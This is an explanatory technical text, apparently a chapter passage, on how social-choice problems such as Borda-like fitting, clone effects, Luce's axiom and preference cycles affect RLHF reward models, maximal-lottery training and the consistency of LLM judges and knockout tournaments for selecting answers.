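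In practice most pairs are never compared, because a language model often writes new responses for each comparison and each response then appears only once. The reward model has to predict the missing results from similarities between texts. The three-response example shows that a reward model can fit the collected data well and still predict these results wrongly, though it doesn't show how often this happens.

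### Why the fitted order follows the Borda count

With balanced sampling, the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rate, which is equivalent to ranking them by Borda count. This assumes unlimited data and a score for each response that can be adjusted independently. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed the result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*, and Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

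The proof starts from the point where the total penalty is smallest. There, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. Raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate against every rival, so a response with a higher score has a higher predicted average. The response with the higher observed average must therefore have the higher score.

A response's average depends on its rivals, so adding an option can reverse the order of two others. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Three people rank them blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. If the data cover only red and blue, blue wins three to two and gets the higher score. With green included, the pairwise votes are as follows:

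| | Votes against red | Votes against blue | Votes against green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red now ranks first because it beats green unanimously. The fitted model puts red about 0.3 above blue and predicts that red wins 58% of their contests, although red actually loses 60% of them. Nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. There is also no cycle, since blue is a Condorcet winner. Under the amendment procedure with sincere voters, blue would win whatever the order.

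Whether red or blue ranks first also depends on how common green is, even though green is nobody's first choice. If a developer draws both responses in each comparison at random from the same source, red ranks first when green makes up more than 20% of the responses, and blue ranks first when green makes up less. The source is normally a language model, so the agenda depends partly on how often the model produces each response.

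Some developers collect several judgements on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that the fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Blue wins two contests, so it returns to first place. A three-way cycle still gives a tie.

### Choosing from four responses instead of two

Showing people more than two responses at once can make matters worse if the reward model keeps its usual formula. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a version of Debreu's bus example, in which the options are "dog", "cat" and "feline" as guesses at a person's favourite pet. Under Luce's axiom, which the formula assumes, adding "feline" wrongly cuts the share of "dog" from a half to a third.

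The mistake can reverse a majority preference. Suppose 60% of people prefer cats to dogs and choose at random between the words "cat" and "feline", while the other 40% choose "dog". "Cat" and "feline" then get 30% of the choices each. A model fitted to these choices scores "dog" highest, although 60% of people would choose "cat" if the only options were "cat" and "dog".

Xu and colleagues produced the same reversal in a training experiment. They used a single prompt, which asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and collected answers from GPT-3.5, which tended to give short answers, and GPT-4, which tended to give more informative ones. GPT-4 also served as the annotators, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. The researchers built two training sets of 800 queries each. Each query in the first set contained one answer from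 each model, and each query in the second contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers.

The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both sets. The reward model trained on pairs almost always scored GPT-4's answers higher, and it predicted about 70% of choices in new pairs. The model trained on menus of four tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher, and its accuracy fell below 50%, worse than guessing. This is expected because the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, getting about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30%.

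The experiment covers only one prompt and no human annotators, but Xu and colleagues also prove the result for a simple population with two tastes. The fit goes wrong if the majority's share of the population is smaller than the average share of its preferred kind of answer on menus that contain both kinds. If a language model already produces the majority's preferred kind 80% of the time and each menu has four answers, that average is 66%, so the fit goes wrong for a majority of 60%. The error is therefore more likely when the language model already gives most people what they want.

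In a pair that contains both kinds, the share is always one half, so any majority is large enough. Xu and colleagues accordingly find that the flaw is "not pronounced" in the standard method, which fits a reward model to pairs and then tunes the language model to score well on it. Breaking a choice into pairs can therefore prevent errors as well as cause them.

The pairs have to come from real pairwise judgements, though. Xu and colleagues suggest that converting choices from larger menus into pairs might help, but warn that this could have its own flaws. The most obvious conversion, recording the chosen answer as beating each of the others, doesn't help here. In 100 menus of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, GPT-3.5's answer would be chosen 30 times and credited with 90 wins over GPT-4 answers. GPT-4's answers would be chosen 70 times but credited with only 70 wins over GPT-3.5.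 If annotators ranked all four answers instead, the pairs would favour GPT-4 by 210 to 90.

Some other training methods are also vulnerable, even when they use pairwise comparisons. Inclusive learning aims to make a language model reflect the range of opinion in a population, and it scores each message by the model's probability of producing it. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea with 10 possible wordings, and 40% prefer one with 100. Fitting the pairwise choices makes each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second. But because the second idea has ten times as many wordings, the model expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time.

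### Copies in the training data

Even the standard method can change its ranking when the data include copies of a response. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove this in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* with three responses that form a cycle, where a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% and c beats a 55%. Each response's win rates, counting a matchup with itself as half a win, sum to 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c, so a ranks first.

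Now suppose the data also contain an exact copy of c. Each response's record against c counts twice, which adds 0.45 to a's total and 0.64 to b's. Response b now leads 2.14 to 2.04, although nobody's preferences have changed. A developer can merge exact copies before training, but it is much harder to decide when two paraphrases count as the same answer.

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others in the data. They represent each response as a point in a space of possible responses, where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the data, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. If a, b and c start with a weight of one third each and the copy takes half of c's weight, the weighted win rates are 0.53 for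 a, 0.50 for b and 0.47 for c. These are the original totals divided by three, so a ranks first again.

They prove that, with this weighting, adding a copy changes the scores arbitrarily little if the copy is close enough. They also tested the method on descriptions of Paris. The language model GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions centred on romance had the highest average score at first, but those centred on art overtook them when the researchers added near-copies. With the weighting, adding near-copies hardly changed the average scores.

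Procaccia and colleagues designed this case to illustrate the problem, and they point out that it doesn't show how common near-copies are in real data. Their proof also assumes many comparisons of every pair. The weights depend on how the developer measures similarity, so the method replaces the choice of which responses to include with the choice of which ones count as similar.

### When the scores contradict everyone

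The Borda result guarantees that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this guarantee can fail when the model must calculate its scores from features of the responses, as real reward models do. Their proof covers scores that are weighted sums of fixed features.

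A small example shows how this can happen. Four answers differ only in length and in the number of sources they cite.

| Answer | Words | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| W | 100 | 0 |
| X | 100 | 1 |
| Y | 600 | 0 |
| Z | 2,100 | 20 |

Suppose 60% of people always prefer the longer answer and 40% the shorter one, but everyone prefers more sources when the lengths are equal. Everyone therefore prefers X to W. In every other pair, the longer answer wins 60% of the time, however much longer it is. A score based on length alone would have to rise steadily with the word count, and would overestimate how often Z wins. Z has by far the most sources, so the model can reduce this error by giving sources a slightly negative weight. When all pairs are equally common, the best fit subtracts about 0.009 per source, which puts W above X.

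A tiny positive weight on sources would have put X above W and left every other pair in the same order. Training did not find this solution because it minimises the total penalty, and one unanimous comparison can affect that total less than several contested ones.

Ge and colleagues' theorem covers a broad family of penalties, not just the Bradley-Terry one. They also show that the fitted order can contradict majorities even when all pairs are equally common. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have since extended the unanimity failure to richer kinds of reward model. These proofs establish that bad cases exist, but not how often they arise. Halpern and colleagues accept that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice, but argue that a method that doesn't respect it fails a basic requirement, since every standard voting rule does respect it.

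One remedy is to change how the model combines the comparisons. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a rule by Ge and colleagues that adapts Copeland's method to weighted sums of features and avoids both failures.

### What pairs cannot reveal

Two options are correlated if people who like one also tend to like the other, as with two similar films. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that no number of pairwise comparisons can identify these correlations, but that choices of the best of three options can.

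Suppose three options have the same average appeal. Choices between any two of them then split evenly, whether the options are unrelated or two of them are almost identical. The similarity shows only when all three are offered together, because the two near-copies then split their share of the choices, as the buses did.

The proof concerns a model in which each option's appeal follows a bell curve across the population and the appeals of different options may be correlated. With three or more options, any such population has the same pairwise results as infinitely many others. Best-of-three choices determine the averages and correlations uniquely, apart from shifts and changes of scale that never affect a choice. The number of choices required grows roughly with the square of the number of options, which is manageable for a fixed list of films but not for the almost unlimited number of responses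 a language model can write.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested this by showing their models how a person ranked four options and asking them to predict the person's choice between two others. On artificial data with strong correlations and equal average appeal, the model trained on three-way choices was right 79% of the time, and the same model trained on pairs did no better than chance. On real ratings of films, jokes and sushi, three-way training beat pairwise training in most tests. But the models trained on three-way choices were at most about two percentage points more accurate than a simple model based on Luce's axiom, because the options differed greatly in average popularity.

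The correlations mattered more when the researchers used the models to choose the best two kinds of sushi for a menu. The simple model picked fatty tuna and ordinary tuna. The model trained on three-way choices picked sea urchin and tuna, because people who dislike one kind of tuna often dislike the other.

This result is consistent with the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 experiment. A choice from a larger menu gives more information than a choice from a pair, but interpreting it with a model that assumes Luce's axiom leads to wrong inferences. A developer who collects three-way choices therefore also needs a model that accounts for similarity between options.

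### Training against pairwise preferences

The main alternative to a reward model aims for a maximal lottery rather than a single score per response. A maximal lottery gives each response a probability of being chosen. On average, people prefer a response drawn from it to one drawn from any other lottery at least half the time.

A Condorcet winner gets 100% probability, so in the colour example the lottery always picks blue, with or without green. In the cycle where each response beats the next 60% of the time, A, B and C get a third each. In an uneven three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. In Procaccia and colleagues' example, this gives about 42% for a, 15% for b and 42% for c. If an exact copy of c were added, the two copies would split c's 42%, and the probabilities of a and b would stay the same.

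Developers can approximate such a lottery with Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It treats training as a game between two language models, where each is rewarded for responses that people would prefer to the other's. In practice, a single model usually trains against its own outputs. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the game's solution is a maximal lottery.

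They also compared the two approaches by training copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name a favourite colour. Each training set contained 2,048 comparisons from an artificial population.

| Preferences in the population | Tuned with a reward model | Trained against pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Red and blue only, blue preferred by 60% | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
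| The same people with green added | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| Three-way cycle | Always one colour, in this run green | Each colour about a third of the time |

The results match the theory closely, but the test used only one prompt and three possible answers. It shows that training can reach the predicted outcomes, but leaves open how much the method would affect ordinary conversations.

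Halpern and colleagues also report a proof by Gölz and colleagues about the average value that people get from the responses. It assumes that each person follows the Bradley-Terry model, with η measuring how reliably people pick the response they value more. When η is large, the best possible average value is, in the worst case, at least about η times what the standard method achieves. For a maximal lottery, the worst-case ratio is about η/2, and no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a lower ratio.

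Whether the lottery's choice is preferable depends partly on what one wants from a collective decision. In the colour example, a maximal lottery always chooses blue because a 60% majority prefers it, even though blue is the last choice of the other 40% and red is nobody's last choice. The Borda count favours broadly acceptable options such as red, and Halpern and colleagues describe its winner as a compromise that no group strongly opposes. Critics reply that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

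It also has practical drawbacks. The developer needs a model that predicts the result for every pair of responses, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider estimating these preferences a central challenge. Users may get different answers to the same question when preferences cycle. Adding a near-copy of a response can still change the lottery's probabilities, however similar the two are. If a new version of c does as well as c against a and b, and people prefer it to c by even the slightest margin, all of c's 42% moves to the new version. This matters little if readers find the two interchangeable, but it means the probability of a particular response can be unstable.

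Halpern and colleagues say that several recent training methods follow the same approach. They also describe an alternative: training a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed percentages for each pair. Each model has a consistent ranking, but the set as a whole can represent a cycle, as a group of voters can.

Training against pairwise preferences removes part of the agenda effect. The lottery depends on the win rate in each pair, not on how often the pair appears, so comparing A with C half as often makes the estimate of that win rate less certain without favouring either response. The agenda can still matter if nobody compares A with C, because the preference model must then predict the result from the other comparisons. If it predicts that A wins, A becomes the predicted Condorcet winner and gets the whole lottery, although 60% of people prefer C to A.

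## Controlled tests of whether LLM judges are consistent

AlpacaEval, a popular test of language models, compares every model with the same baseline, GPT-4-Turbo. An LLM judge reads each model's answers to 805 instructions next to the baseline's, and the models' win rates determine their ranking. This agenda requires few comparisons, but it relies on the assumption that a different baseline would give the same ranking. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of that assumption.

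Two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared three models' answers to each instruction. Each judge saw every pair of answers twice in each order, and the probabilities it gave to the two answers were averaged. An average between 47.5% and 52.5% counted as a tie. GPT-4-Turbo's three pairwise results were inconsistent on 4% of instructions when the models differed clearly in quality and on 8% when all three were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's results were inconsistent on 21% to 23% of instructions, however similar the models were.

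Most of these cases involved ties rather than true cycles. The count includes any three results that no ranking with ties could produce, such as A tying with B, B tying with C, and A beating C. A judge that overlooks small differences, like the employer who ignored small gaps in IQ scores, can easily produce that pattern. Counting only true cycles lowers the rates to between 0.25% and 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.25% and 2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. A judge that tossed coins would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

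### Rankings that depend on the baseline

Xu and colleagues also ran a round robin between 20 models, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. When they averaged the results over all instructions, no three models formed a cycle. The ranking still depended on which model was the baseline. When they used each model as the baseline in turn, only four models kept the same rank throughout.

The choice of baseline can change the ranking even when the majority results contain no cycle. Suppose model A wins 60% of its comparisons with X, and B wins 58%. Against a stronger model, Y, A wins 40% and B wins 43%. If A also beats B, and Y beats X, the majority results give the ranking Y, A, B, X. But A ranks ahead of B when X is the baseline and behind B when Y is. This reversal can't happen under the Bradley-Terry model, because an LLM with a higher score must do better against every opponent. The baseline determines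 which pairs the judge compares, so the change in ranking is an agenda effect.

These changes in rank don't prove that the judge is inconsistent. Each instruction counts as one vote, so a judge can be consistent on every instruction and the models can still form a cycle overall, as in the three-voter example. Models with different strengths can also do better against some baselines than others. Some of the changes are probably due to chance, since a win rate from 805 instructions can easily be off by a couple of percentage points.

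Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the whole round robin brought the ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. This measure is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so with 20 models, the rankings agreed on 177 of the 190 pairs instead of 173. Both figures include a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. That correction has a larger effect than the round robin, since AlpacaEval's ranking agrees on only 155 pairs without it.

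The round robin also used ten times as many comparisons, so part of its gain may come from the extra data rather than the variety of opponents. Xu and colleagues found that a schedule with fewer comparisons did almost as well. It matches each new model mainly with opponents of similar estimated strength, and the twentieth model needs only five opponents.

### Position bias

A judge with position bias favours an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. This can cause an agenda effect, which is a separate problem that depends on which pairs the judge compares. Suppose a judge considers three answers equally good but picks whichever comes first in the prompt 60% of the time. Under the amendment procedure, the last answer to enter would win 40% of the time if the prompt always listed the survivor first, and 60% of the time if it always listed the newcomer first. Without the bias, it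 would win half the time. A judge that always picked the first answer would produce a complete cycle if the prompts listed A before B, B before C, and C before A.

The order in which the answers were shown accounts for nearly all of GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistency in the test with three similar models. On 217 of the 805 instructions, it preferred the same answer in both orders for all three pairs, and only one of its 68 inconsistent results came from those instructions. On more than 96% of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one preference when the order was reversed. Its verdicts in the two orders tended to cancel out, which is why it had so many ties and so few true cycles.

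The usual remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders and average the results. Compared with a single random order, this reduced GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistent results by 17% to 44%. When each pair was judged once in a random order, a cycle also appeared among whole models: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B. Averaging doesn't determine which answer wins when the two orders disagree. A knockout still has to eliminate one, and a rule such as "keep the survivor" would make the order of entry matter again.

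Reducing position bias doesn't necessarily make a judge's results more consistent with one another. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to reason step by step before choosing, the number of instructions on which order made no difference rose from 217 to 301, but the number of inconsistent results also rose, from 68 to 153. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria instead reduced inconsistent results slightly, from 68 to 64.

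### Why the reported rates differ so much

Published rates of inconsistency range from under 1% to 68%, mostly because researchers count different things. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) counted true cycles. Four models judged eight summaries of each of 30 documents, comparing every pair three times. For coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of all groups of three summaries formed a cycle, depending on the judge.

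Eight summaries make 56 groups of three, so even rare cycles are likely to turn up somewhere. Between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle, and for fluency one judge produced cycles in 67% of them. Cycles were concentrated in a few documents. On the worst one, Mistral Small 3.1 produced cycles in 17 of the 56 groups, slightly more than expected from coin tosses.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, reports higher rates: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Its test applies only when two results form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, so that the third can be checked against them. This excludes many consistent groups of three but no cycles. A judge's rate can therefore be up to three times as high on this measure as it would be across all groups of three, and a judge that picked at random would score 50%.

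*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure. It counts as inconsistent every answer in a cyclic group, where a chain of wins or ties leads from each answer to every other. If a judge ranks seven answers in perfect order, except that the last beats the first, all seven count as inconsistent, although only 5 of the 35 groups of three are cycles.

| What counts as inconsistent | Judge | Rate |
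|---|---|---|
| Three results that fit no ranking, ties included (Xu and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 4–8% |
| The same | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21–23% |
| True cycles, out of all groups of three (Gupta and Kumar) | Four models, on coherence | 0.8–4.1% |
| True cycles, out of groups with a chain (*LFQA-HP-1M*) | GPT-4o, Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 | 4.7–15.3% |
| Answers in a cyclic group (Yu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Max | 68% |

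By the simplest measure, a few per cent of groups of three options form cycles. All these judges are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, whose rates may differ.

### The coefficient of consistency

The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a standard measure in 1940. Their coefficient of consistency compares the number of cyclic groups of three, T, with the largest number possible for n items:

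ζ = 1 − T / T_max

T_max, the largest possible number of three-item cycles among n items, is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. A judge with no cycles scores 1, and a judge with T_max cycles scores 0. The number of wins for each item is enough to count the cycles. An item with s wins beats both other items in s(s − 1)/2 groups of three. Every group without a cycle has exactly one such item, so adding up s(s − 1)/2 over all items gives the number of groups without cycles. The remaining groups are cycles.

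In the four-option example from the theorems on agendas, a beats b, b beats c and d, c beats d, and c and d beat a. If we add a fifth option, e, that beats all the others, e has 4 wins, b and c have 2 each, and a and d have 1 each. Five options form ten groups of three. Option e beats both other options in six of these groups, and b and c each do so in one. The remaining two groups are cycles. T_max is 5, so the coefficient is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

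This coefficient is fairly low, but the agenda can't change the winner, because option e is a Condorcet winner and survives any order of the amendment procedure. Suppose instead that three of the five options form a cycle and each of them beats both of the remaining options. With only one cycle, the coefficient is 0.8, yet the agenda decides which of the three wins. Someone who only needs a winner should therefore check for cycles among the leading options, which the coefficient doesn't show.

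The coefficient also depends on the number of items. For a given share of groups of three that are cycles, it falls as the list grows, approaching one minus four times that share. A judge that picks at random averages 0.5 with five items and nearly 0 with a hundred. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) reports a coefficient of 0.97 for Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer on a fixed list instead of writing text. In a round robin of 80 responses, 639 of the 82,160 groups of three were cycles, or 0.8%. The paper also reports that when swapping the order of two responses changed the result, Jev had mostly rated the pair nearly even.

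### Ranking people for housing and emergency care

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) applied the coefficient to decisions about who should get help first. They used records of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who had sought homelessness services in St. Louis, and of 500 emergency patients in Boston. Three small open models judged which of two households was more vulnerable, or which of two patients a doctor should see first.

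Pokharel and colleagues did two runs, each with a different random 40% of the pairs, because comparing everyone with everyone would have been too expensive. They then compared the resulting rankings. The table gives the coefficient of consistency within a run, followed by the Kendall correlation between the two rankings.

| Cases | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B (distilled) | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
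| Young people | 0.92 / 0.923 | 0.85 / 0.887 | 0.84 / 0.925 |
| Families | 0.87 / 0.880 | 0.82 / 0.885 | 0.79 / 0.930 |
| Emergency patients | 0.90 / 0.895 | 0.84 / 0.896 | 0.82 / 0.897 |

Llama had the fewest cycles in every data set, but Qwen's rankings always changed least between runs. In the data on families, for example, Qwen had the most cycles but by far the most stable ranking. The evidence from the other data sets is weaker, because Llama and Qwen were almost equally stable on young people and all three models were almost equally stable on emergency patients.

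A judge can have either property without the other. One that picked a random ranking before each run and followed it exactly would never produce a cycle, but its rankings would be unrelated from one run to the next. The professor whose ranking of meeting places changes with the day is a milder case. A judge that gave the same cyclical answers every time would have a low coefficient, but its final ranking could be perfectly stable.

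Comparing the runs also gives a rough idea of the size of an agenda effect. The two runs ordered 3.5% to 7.4% of all pairs of people differently, depending on the judge and the data. The runs were meant to differ only in which pairs the judge compared, although random variation in its answers will have contributed too. A household near the cut-off for housing could get a place in one run but not the other.

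Pokharel and colleagues found that the share of cycles stayed about the same as they increased the number of cases. This is expected whatever causes the judges' errors, because they drew their smaller sets at random from a fixed list, and random subsets have the same expected share of cycles as the full list. In a Bradley-Terry model with evenly spaced scores, the share should fall as the list grows, because more of the pairs are far apart and easy to judge. The result doesn't support their conclusion that the judges' errors don't follow this pattern. It does support their practical advice that a complete round robin of 30 cases, which takes 435 comparisons, is enough to estimate how often a judge's answers cycle. If cycles are rare but the rankings still change between runs, the remedy is to compare more pairs.

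### Adding an option

In all these tests, the judge sees two answers at a time. Other tests check Luce's condition, under which adding a third option should leave the odds between the first two unchanged. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested this on Jev with nearly 300,000 calls, using hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. Jev had to pick the right label for a short text, such as a bank customer's question. They first offered it the right label and the most tempting wrong one, then added a third. They measured changes in the odds only for texts where Jev had some doubt between the first two labels, about a quarter of the total.

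Every kind of added label changed the odds by more than random variation could explain. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically shifted the log-odds by about 0.2, enough to move a 70% chance to 66% or 74%. The shifts grew as the list got longer, reaching about 1 with 255 labels, which would move a 70% chance to 46% or 86%.

Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label repeats Debreu's bus example. Before the addition, the right label had 66% of the probability. It should have fallen to about 49% under Luce's rule and stayed at 66% under elimination by aspects. It fell to 64%, close to the second prediction. But the two wordings of the wrong label split the rest unequally, with 24% for the original and 12% for the paraphrase.

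These shifts seldom changed the final choice. On the banking questions, adding one label changed Jev's top choice in 5% to 6% of cases, or 15% if the label was a paraphrase. When Rajput and colleagues repeated the question without adding a label, the top choice changed in 1% of cases. Language models that read the options in a prompt may be more sensitive. In the same test, a small Qwen model shifted by 0.7 to 1.1 when one label was added.

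Asking a separate yes/no question about each label almost eliminated the dependence on the list, but Jev then picked the right label 8.7 percentage points less often. So scoring options separately can prevent this problem while considerably reducing accuracy. Jev's task had right answers, unlike most judging of text. The section on public leaderboards covers a test with menus of three chatbot answers.

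*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found a similar contrast between choices and odds in twelve language models that answered without reasoning first. The models chose between investments described by their expected return and risk. When they chose A over B and B over C, eleven of the models also chose A over C at least 95% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 86% of the time. These figures average over both orders of the options.

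Buchanan and Foster then added a third investment with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the others. On their index, 1 means that the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other did not change. Scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, equivalent to a change of about 17% in the odds, to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B, a 15-fold change. The models thus had a fairly stable order of preference, but the strength of each preference depended on which options were offered.

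Position had a large effect when the options were equally good. When offered two identical investments, ten of the twelve models favoured one position by more than 85% to 15%. This bias is harmless when the options are identical, but if a knockout between several near-equal answers shows each pair in only one order, the result could depend largely on which answer each prompt lists first.

### Whether fewer cycles mean better judgements

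A judge that always preferred the longer answer would never produce a cycle, but it would often be wrong. GPT-3.5-Turbo may be a real example, since it is a much weaker judge than GPT-4-Turbo but had about as few true cycles. Xu and colleagues suggest that once averaging had cancelled its position bias, other fixed biases, such as a preference for length, determined its judgments.

Cycles are a better guide to accuracy when a judge's errors are random. Pokharel and colleagues simulated judges that followed the Bradley-Terry model and found that those with a higher coefficient produced rankings closer to the true order. But the coefficient can't be used to tell whether a judge's errors are random or systematic.

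Among the four judges of summaries, fewer cycles did not always mean closer agreement with people. Llama 3.1 70B had the fewest cycles on coherence, and its overall ranking of the eight summarisation systems agreed with people's on 22 of 28 pairs. GPT-4o mini had nearly twice as many cycles but agreed on 24. Mistral Small had the most cycles and agreed on only 15, barely better than chance. Gupta and Kumar also removed the cycles by reversing as few results as possible. Compared with counting wins, this raised agreement by one pair for Llama, lowered it by one for GPT-4o mini and made no difference for the other two.

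Yu and colleagues tried to prevent cycles through training instead. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare the answers of 14 models in both orders, and used its judgements to train a smaller judge, Qwen2.5 7B. Their method, ELSPR, finds the cyclic groups among the answers to each question, then ranks the answers in each group by number of wins and discards any judgement that conflicts with the ranking. This removed about 20% of the training data.

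Training the smaller judge on the filtered data instead of all the data reduced the share of answers in cyclic groups from 64.3% to 50.5%. Removing a random 20% of the data made almost no difference, so the improvement came from which data was removed. But agreement with human raters rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, which could easily be chance with about 650 questions. Qwen2.5-Max itself had 68% of answers in cyclic groups, more than the judge trained on filtered data, yet it agreed with human raters more often (68.9%).

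## Tests of knockouts and sorting for picking the best answer

A language model that gets a problem wrong on its first attempt will often get it right on one of the next few. Best-of-n selection takes advantage of this by having the model write n answers and then picking one. If the answers are short, such as numbers, the procedure can pick the most common one. That fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one, and it doesn't work for essays, where every answer is different. The alternative is a knockout judged by an LLM.

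### Why a knockout can work

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, analysed a knockout in which N answers meet in random pairs and the judge compares each pair K times. The answer that wins more of those comparisons advances, and a random draw settles ties. Their proof makes two assumptions about the problem:

- The model has some chance, p_gen, of writing a correct answer.
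- Whenever the judge compares a correct answer with an incorrect one, it picks the correct one with a probability of at least p_comp, which is above one half.

In a knockout of r rounds, the chance of ending with an incorrect answer is then at most

(1 − p_gen)^N + r × exp(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²)

The first term is the chance that none of the N answers is correct. The second covers the judge's errors. A correct answer has to get through r rounds, and its chance of losing any of them to an incorrect answer shrinks exponentially as K grows. Increasing both N and K therefore brings the failure rate towards zero, using at most (K + 1) × N calls to the model.

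Writing more answers is enough to make the winner of a knockout more likely to be correct, even if the judge compares each pair only once. Suppose 20% of answers are correct, and the judge picks the correct answer 70% of the time when it compares one with an incorrect answer. After one round, 26% of the survivors are correct on average. The chance that the final answer is correct is 43% with 8 answers, 72% with 64 and 94% with 1,024.

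In terms of the agenda theorems, the second assumption means that every answer in the top cycle is correct. The judge's preferences may still cycle among the correct answers or among the incorrect ones, but with enough repetition a correct answer will win every bracket that contains one.

The assumption is demanding because it must hold for every such pair. If the judge prefers a persuasive wrong answer to the right one 60% of the time, repeating the comparison lowers the right answer's chance of winning from 40% in a single comparison to 27% in a best-of-nine contest. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) deals with the extreme case, in which the judge repeats the same error every time but approximate sorting is still possible. If each comparison has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, a method cited in the paper very probably keeps every item's distance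 from its true place within a limit that grows only logarithmically with the length of the list.

Chen and colleagues also propose a league, in which each answer meets several random opponents and the one with the highest average win rate is chosen. The judge can then be consistently wrong about some pairs, as long as some correct answer has a higher average than every incorrect one. This assumption fails if an incorrect answer does unusually well against the other answers. It neither implies nor follows from the assumption behind the knockout.

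One test of the knockout and the league used GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and a mixture of two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The knockout's accuracy rose from 45% with one answer to 55% with 64. On the questions that seemed to meet the assumptions in an earlier run, accuracy rose from 55% to 80% and then levelled off, probably because the earlier run gave only a rough estimate of p_comp. Given the same answers, the league and the knockout performed about equally well.

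### Aspect-wise tournaments

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) ran knockouts of eight answers in which five judges voted on each match. The judges were copies of one small model with different instructions, such as looking for calculation errors or assessing knowledge of the subject. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and was allowed to call a tie. If its choice changed with the order, a random draw decided its vote.

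Guan and Du compared the knockout with three other ways of choosing among eight answers: taking the most common answer, taking the one a reward model scored highest, and having the same five judges approve or reject each answer separately. The answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The five tests were two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME and HMMT), multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and two chess tasks. The knockout did best in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and test.

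Asking five different questions worked much better than asking the same question five times. On GPT-5.2's answers to AIME problems, a general judge, asked only which solution was better, reached 66.7% accuracy with one judgement per match and 69.3% with five. The five specialised judges reached 82.7%. This suggests that the general judge tended to repeat its errors, in which case more repetition would have helped little.

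Guan and Du also drew five random brackets for every problem to find out how much the draw mattered.

| Answers and test | Best other method | Knockout, main run | Knockout, range over five draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HMMT | 50.5% | 54.8% | 53.8–58.1% |
| GPT-5.2, HMMT | 36.6% | 39.8% | 36.6–40.9% |
| GPT-5.2, AIME | 78.0% | 82.7% | 80.7–84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 48.0% | 49.7% | 49.0–50.3% |
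| GPT-5.2, chess validity | 62.0% | 70.0% | 68.7–71.3% |

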